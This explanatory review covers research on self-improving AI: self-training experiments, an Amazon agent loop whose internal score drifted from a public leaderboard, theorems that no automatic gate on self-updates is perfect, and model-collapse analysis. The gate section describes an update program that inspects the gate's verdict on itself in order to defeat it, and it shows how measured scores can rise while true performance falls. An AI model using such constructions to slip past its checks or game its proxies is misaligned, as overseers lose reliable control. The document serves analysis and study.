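Self-training also seems to have taught the model little that it couldn't already do. The share of puzzles it solved at least once in 32 tries rose only from 78.0% to 78.8% over three rounds. Qi and colleagues conclude that training mainly made the model more likely to give answers it could already find. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because a puzzle with five characters has only 32 possible answers, and 32 random guesses would include the right one about 64% of the time. But Qi and colleagues saw the same pattern on MATH500, a set of math problems whose answers are much harder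 to guess.

The main exception was Gemma 3 12B. Qi and colleagues had the model criticise and revise its answers over several turns, then train on cases where it judged that a revision had turned a wrong answer into a right one. Its score rose from 47.5% to 52.8%, which was 87% of the gain from training with true answers (53.6%). However, the comparison used only one round of training with true answers, and a second round had added almost 7 points for the 4B model. The revision method left the 1B model's score unchanged at 7.8%.

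Gains were small on material that was harder to check. After training on 20,000 prompts that included proofs and scientific questions, the 4B model improved from 75.8% to 77.4% on MATH500. Qi and colleagues suspect that its judge could not reliably spot plausible but flawed reasoning. This fits Chen and colleagues' finding that, across the field, self-improvement is strongest when the checks are strongest.

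### How long the gains last

Self-training may plateau because a model runs out of new questions. In *RemoteZero* (2026), a model for reasoning about images of the Earth improved from 63.2% to 71.3% over six rounds of self-training and was close to levelling off. It continued to improve when the researchers kept enlarging the pool of questions. A sealed system would have to write those questions itself. *MM-Zero* (2026) uses no external data to train models that handle both images and text, and its models were still improving in the fifth round.

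None of these runs is long enough to test a claim about unlimited improvement, and a test with a maximum score of 100% couldn't measure it even in a longer run. Gemma 3 4B gained 9.7, 2.6 and 0.8 points in its three rounds. If each later gain were 30% of the one before, the score would level off at about 44.5%. If the gains shrank more slowly, it could go much higher, and three noisy results are too few to tell which would happen.

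The plateaus don't refute Schaul's claim either, because it assumes an aligned critic and broad data. These models judged their own output badly and mostly practised one kind of puzzle. They were also small, and revision worked better as model size increased, so models that are much stronger might get further.

### An internal score that stopped being useful

*A-Evolve-Training* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at Amazon in which AI agents took over the work of a research team. In each of four rounds, eight agents changed the data and methods for training a 30-billion-parameter model, ran the training and recorded the results. Another agent then rewrote the search plan for the next round. The system entered a public competition in logical reasoning, so it had a place on a public leaderboard as well as an internal score.

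| Round | Internal score | Leaderboard score |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.79 | 0.80 |
| 1 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| 2 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| 3 | 0.93 | 0.85 |
| 4 | 0.89 | 0.86 |

In round 3, the agents raised the internal score to a record, largely by improving on equations, a weak category, but the leaderboard score barely moved. For round 4, the planning agent stopped asking for higher internal scores and asked for changes that might lower them while raising the leaderboard score. The final model came eighth among roughly 4,000 entries, one point behind the best human entry.

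Shi and colleagues regard this change of plan as a discovery by the system. The discovery was less independent than this suggests, because the planning agent already had fixed instructions to prioritize the leaderboard over the internal score and to watch the gap between them. The last gain, from 0.85 to 0.86, is small and comes from a single campaign.

No person intervened during the four rounds, but the loop was not closed. An agent fetched the leaderboard after every round, which brought outside feedback into the search, and Schaul's set-up rules that out. By the internal score alone, round 3 would have looked like the agents' greatest success and round 4 like a step backwards.

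## Formal limits and the paper's reception up to late 2026

In the Amazon experiment, a public leaderboard showed that the agents' internal score had stopped being useful. A closed system has no leaderboard, so it must rely on the checks its builders put in at the start. Two theoretical papers from 2026 examine what such checks can guarantee. Neither cites Schaul, but both are relevant to his worry that feedback may drift from what people wanted.

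### Why no automatic gate is perfect

Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026), in *The Self-Improvement Problem*, consider an agent that proposes updates to itself, where the agent and each update are computer programs. A third program, the gate, compares the update with the current agent and must always return a verdict. In practice, the gate might be a test suite, a reward model or an automated reviewer. Moser and colleagues prove that no gate can accept every real improvement and reject every other update.

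The proof uses a very simple measure of quality. A program scores 1 if, given the input 0, it stops and outputs 1. Otherwise it scores 0. Suppose the current agent scores 0, and the proposed update works like this:

1. It runs the gate on its own code, to find out whether the gate would accept it.
2. If the verdict is "accept", it outputs 0.
3. If the verdict is "reject", it outputs 1.

The gate is wrong whether it accepts or rejects this update. If it accepts, the update scores 0 and is no better than the current agent. If it rejects, the update scores 1 and would have been a real improvement. A classical theorem by the logician Stephen Kleene guarantees that a program that checks its own code exists, despite the apparent circularity.

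Adding randomness doesn't help. Suppose a gate flips coins and is wrong at most a third of the time. A slower program could try every possible sequence of flips and take the majority answer. That program would be a perfect gate, which the proof rules out. Keeping the gate's code secret makes the update it gets wrong harder to find, but that update still exists.

A gate on updates can avoid accepting bad ones. The proof-driven Gödel machine does this if its proof system is sound, but Moser and colleagues show that it must miss infinitely many good updates.

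Schaul's thesis can still hold despite this result, because an agent can keep improving even if its gate rejects many good updates, as long as it accepts enough others. The theorem also concerns the worst case, so it guarantees that every gate has an update that defeats it but doesn't establish how often a learning agent would produce one. Moser and colleagues stress that the theorem doesn't rule out self-improvement or useful gates for restricted settings.

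The problem disappears if the gate evaluates only what a program does within a fixed time and considers a limited number of proposals. The gate can then run each candidate and check the result. The troublesome update scores 0 because running the gate takes longer than the time limit. Schaul assumes that every language game ends, and games with a time limit set in advance would avoid the problem in this way, although time limits create a different problem.

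### Rising scores and falling performance

Moser and colleagues construct a series of updates in which the measured score rises every time while the true score falls. In a version with ten tasks, the gate's measured score counts the tasks that the program solves within the time limit, and the true score counts all the tasks it eventually solves. The first program solves all ten, but none within the limit. Each update makes the program fast enough to solve one more task in time, but no longer able to solve another.

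| Updates so far | Solved in time (gate's score) | Solved late | Not solved | Solved in total (true score) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| 1 | 1 | 8 | 1 | 9 |
| 2 | 2 | 6 | 2 | 8 |
| 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 7 |
| 4 | 4 | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| 5 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 |

This example supports Schaul's worry about feedback. The gate never changes, it makes no mistakes by its own standard, and nobody is trying to fool it, yet the agent gets worse by following it. But the example doesn't show that a learning agent would get worse in this way, because the gate would also accept updates that speed up one task without giving up on any.

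The example is also milder than the failures Schaul has in mind. This gate never gives credit for a task the program can't do, so the true score can't fall below the measured one. An agent that reached a measured score of ten would solve all ten tasks. A critic that rewards confident wrong answers can give an agent a higher score than its true one.

Moser and colleagues suggest periodically retesting the agent with a longer time limit, which would expose the loss. A closed system could do this on its own, since it needs only more computing time. This is an exception to Schaul's point that learning can't correct its own feedback. Extra computation can correct a proxy that is just the observer's own test with a shorter time limit, but not one that measures the wrong thing.

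The theorems don't cover a gate that uses a person's judgment, because such a gate isn't purely a computer program. Moser and colleagues take this as a reason to base decisions on something outside the loop. However, the exemption follows from their definitions and isn't evidence that people would judge updates more accurately.

### Copying is not improving

Zenil (2026), in *On the Limits of Self-Improving in LLMs*, analyzes a model that trains on its own output. With perfect learning and unlimited samples, the new model is identical to the old one. The model gradually loses variety when samples are limited, because a rare output may be missing from the sample, and a model that only copies the sample can't produce it again.

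Zenil measures variety by the chance that two random outputs differ. If each model copies the frequencies in N outputs from the previous model, this chance is multiplied on average by 1 − 1/N each round. With 1,000 outputs per round, variety halves after about 693 rounds. But if that number doubled every round, the model would keep about 99.8% of its variety forever. A closed system with ever more computing power could therefore avoid this kind of narrowing, though it still wouldn't improve.

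Outside data can correct the model. Write P for the true distribution of the data, Q_t for the model's distribution at step t, and α_t for the weight of outside data in training at that step. If the model fits the mixture perfectly, then

Q_{t+1} = α_t P + (1 − α_t) Q_t,

and each step multiplies the gap between the model and the truth by 1 − α_t. After t steps, the share of the original error that remains is

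(1 − α_1)(1 − α_2) ⋯ (1 − α_t).

The result depends on how quickly the weights shrink:

- With weights of 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, the remaining share is 1/2 × 2/3 × 3/4 ⋯, which equals 1/(t + 1) and falls to zero.
- With weights of 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, it is 3/4 × 8/9 × 15/16 ⋯, which levels off at one half.
- With no outside data, it stays at 1.

In the first two cases, the weight of outside data shrinks towards zero, but only the first model reaches the truth, because the outcome depends on the total amount of correction over time. That total grows without limit in the first case (1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + ⋯) but never exceeds 0.65 in the second (1/4 + 1/9 + 1/16 + ⋯).

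The formula replaces a stronger claim from the first version of the paper, in January 2026, where Zenil claimed to prove that a model must degenerate if the share of outside data tends to zero. In the revised version, Zenil withdraws this as a universal law. He also withdraws the claim that searching for short programs that explain the data can escape the data-processing inequality, a theorem that processing data cannot add information about its source. He still recommends such searches.

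The new formula may be too optimistic because it leaves out noise. Suppose each round of training adds a random error of the same typical size. If outside data gets weights of 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, the variance of the accumulated error grows without limit, about a third as fast as with no outside data. A constant weight of 10% would hold it to about 5.3 times the variance from a single round. So something close to the January claim holds if the noise stays constant, and the milder conclusion requires the noise to shrink, for example because the samples keep growing.

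### Experiments with hidden rules

Zenil also tested a closed loop directly. A program received the first eight bits of a sequence and had to work out the rule that generated it. There were 48 such rules. In each of 14 rounds, the program received one more bit, either from its own best guess at the rule or from the true sequence.

| Source of each new bit | Accuracy on 64 further bits | Rules found |
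|---|---|---|
| The program's own guess | 53.8% | 2.1% |
| The true sequence, at a random position | 99.0% | 87.5% |
| The true sequence, where the likeliest rules disagreed most | 100% | 100% |

In all three versions, the program's chosen rule fitted every bit it had accepted, so a good fit was no sign of progress. Without outside bits, its accuracy was close to the 50% expected from coin flips. Schaul's philosophers would face the same difficulty in chemistry. The experiment doesn't test a proof checker, though. Zenil calls the outside source a verifier, but it supplied new facts about the sequence, whereas a proof checker only confirms what follows from facts already in the system.

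Another of Zenil's experiments supports Schaul. The program received only 16 bits but could search through progressively longer candidate rules. The most accurate search method correctly predicted 74.8% of the next 64 bits, compared with 54.4% for a small neural network that had learned only to predict the next bit. More computation did extract more from the same evidence, but the search had a large advantage because the researchers had included the correct rule among its 11,250 candidates.

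### What counts as "closed"

Much of the disagreement between Zenil and Schaul comes from how they use the word "closed". Zenil counts a proof checker or the rules of a game as grounding, because their results don't depend on the model's own judgments, so he doesn't consider a system that learns from them closed. Schaul treats the proof checker as part of the closed system, since it brings in no outside information after the start.

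Yang, Xerri and colleagues (2026) define self-improvement differently in *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models*. Their survey describes it as a "closed-loop lifecycle", meaning that it runs without continuous human supervision. The loop may include verifiers, critics or even a separate teacher model, and it may collect outside data.

| System | Closed for Schaul? | Closed for Zenil? | Automatic, as Yang and colleagues require? |
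|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play at Go under fixed rules | Yes | No | Yes |
| A model that retrains on its own unchecked text | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A robot laboratory that plans and runs experiments | No | No | Yes |
| Training on live human ratings | No | No | No |

Schaul and Zenil would agree that the Go program can improve and that the model training on unchecked text has no feedback to guide it. They differ more over whether a sealed system could have a good enough critic for open-ended subjects such as medicine. Schaul thinks it could in principle, though no one yet knows how to build one. Zenil argues that a system's "proposals must encounter something they do not control", and warns that if a critic changes along with the agent, its judgments may come to match the agent's.

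Some evidence supports that warning. Zenil compared how 26 language models predicted simple sequences of digits. Models from the same family departed from a large set of simple rules in more similar ways (average correlation 0.47) than models from different families (0.29). A critic from the same family as the agent may therefore share its blind spots. Zenil calls the family comparison exploratory because the researchers chose that test after seeing the result of another.

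Zenil also says that a system would refute the argument if it kept making discoveries that outsiders could verify, in changing fields, with no independent evaluation and without building and testing explicit models of how things work. The puzzle-solving loop that Qi and colleagues tested falls well short of this, as its gains shrank quickly.

A little outside checking may help a lot. Chen and colleagues describe the *Mirror Loop* study, in which models from three companies criticised and revised their own answers for ten rounds. The change in content between rounds fell by 55%, so the models were increasingly rewording what they already had. A single verification step in the third round made the content change more again.

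### A checklist for the field

In their July 2026 survey, Chen and colleagues call Schaul's paper the clearest positive statement of when self-improvement can continue, and write that its conditions have become "the field's implicit design checklist". In their reading, much of the experimental literature shows what happens when one of the conditions fails. Poor feedback leads to self-confirming loops, in which a model rewards its own confident mistakes, and poor coverage leads a model that invents its own tasks to settle on a narrow range of them.

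This is good evidence that the conditions are useful for organising the field, but weaker evidence that the paper influenced it. Researchers can follow an "implicit" checklist without having read the paper, and Schaul derived the first two conditions from reward and exploration, ideas that reinforcement learning already had. Theory is also a small part of the field, with only 60 of the survey's 1,250 papers in the category for foundations, limits and safety.

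Chen and colleagues also describe a failure that the checklist misses, "frame lock-in", in which a system has accurate feedback and varied data but keeps pursuing a question that is no longer worth answering. Schaul's definitions exclude this failure because performance is whatever the observer measures, and the observer's standard is fixed. In real research, deciding what to measure is part of the job, and a sealed system could not learn that its observer had lost interest in the original question.

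Chen and colleagues write in their survey that nobody has established how much outside information a system needs to keep improving. They cite Zenil's January claim that a vanishing share of outside information leads to decline, but Zenil's revised formula suggests measuring the total correction over time instead of the share at any one moment.

### The debate over self-improving AI

Public debate in 2026 has mostly been about recursive self-improvement in the common sense of AI helping to build better AI. Schaul's tipping point, after which most of a system's improvement comes from the system itself, is also relevant to that debate. Chen and colleagues cite an essay in which Anthropic reported that, as of May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code the company added to its shared codebase.

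That figure doesn't show that Anthropic had passed the tipping point, because it measures Claude's share of the code rather than its share of the improvement. If a researcher picks the one experiment in ten that is worth running and Claude writes all the code for it, there is no obvious way to divide the credit. According to Chen and colleagues, the essay identifies the choice of research problems as the remaining bottleneck, and people still make that choice.

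AI laboratories are also open systems. They run new experiments, collect new data and buy new chips, and their staff can replace a reward that has gone wrong. The speed of a laboratory's progress therefore wouldn't show whether a sealed system could keep improving. Laboratories provide more useful evidence about particular kinds of feedback. Google's AlphaEvolve, for example, uses language models to write programs and an automatic evaluator to score them. It has found faster code for multiplying matrices and better ways to schedule work in Google's data centres. This suggests that automatic scoring can support advances in engineering, but it is little evidence about feedback for tasks that no program can score.

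In *Lossy self-improvement*, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert (2026) argues that self-improvement is real but won't cause a sudden takeoff. An intelligence explosion would require models that can keep improving themselves, gains that grow with each generation, and no loss of efficiency along the way. Lambert expects friction to undermine all three, so that progress looks more linear than exponential in hindsight.

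One source of friction is that the research that AI can automate is too narrow. An agent can try to lower a single number, such as a model's error on a test set, but a lower error doesn't always make the model more useful. Lambert thinks the best researchers stand out by making many ideas work together, which requires balancing many measures at once. This is a practical version of Schaul's feedback problem, which the Amazon agents also ran into.

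Lambert forecasts how fast improvement will be, while Schaul addresses whether it has a ceiling. They could both be right, because linear progress that never stopped would eventually pass any given level.

The speed of self-improvement may depend on computing power, Schaul's third condition. Chen and colleagues describe a study by Whitfill and Wu, who used data on four AI companies from 2014 to 2024 to estimate whether more research work can make up for a shortage of computing power. In their basic model it can, so automated researchers could speed up progress without more chips. In a second model, which accounts for the scale of the largest training runs, the shortage holds progress back despite the extra research. If such shortages are temporary, as Schaul assumes, they could delay a system's improvement but wouldn't limit how far it could improve.
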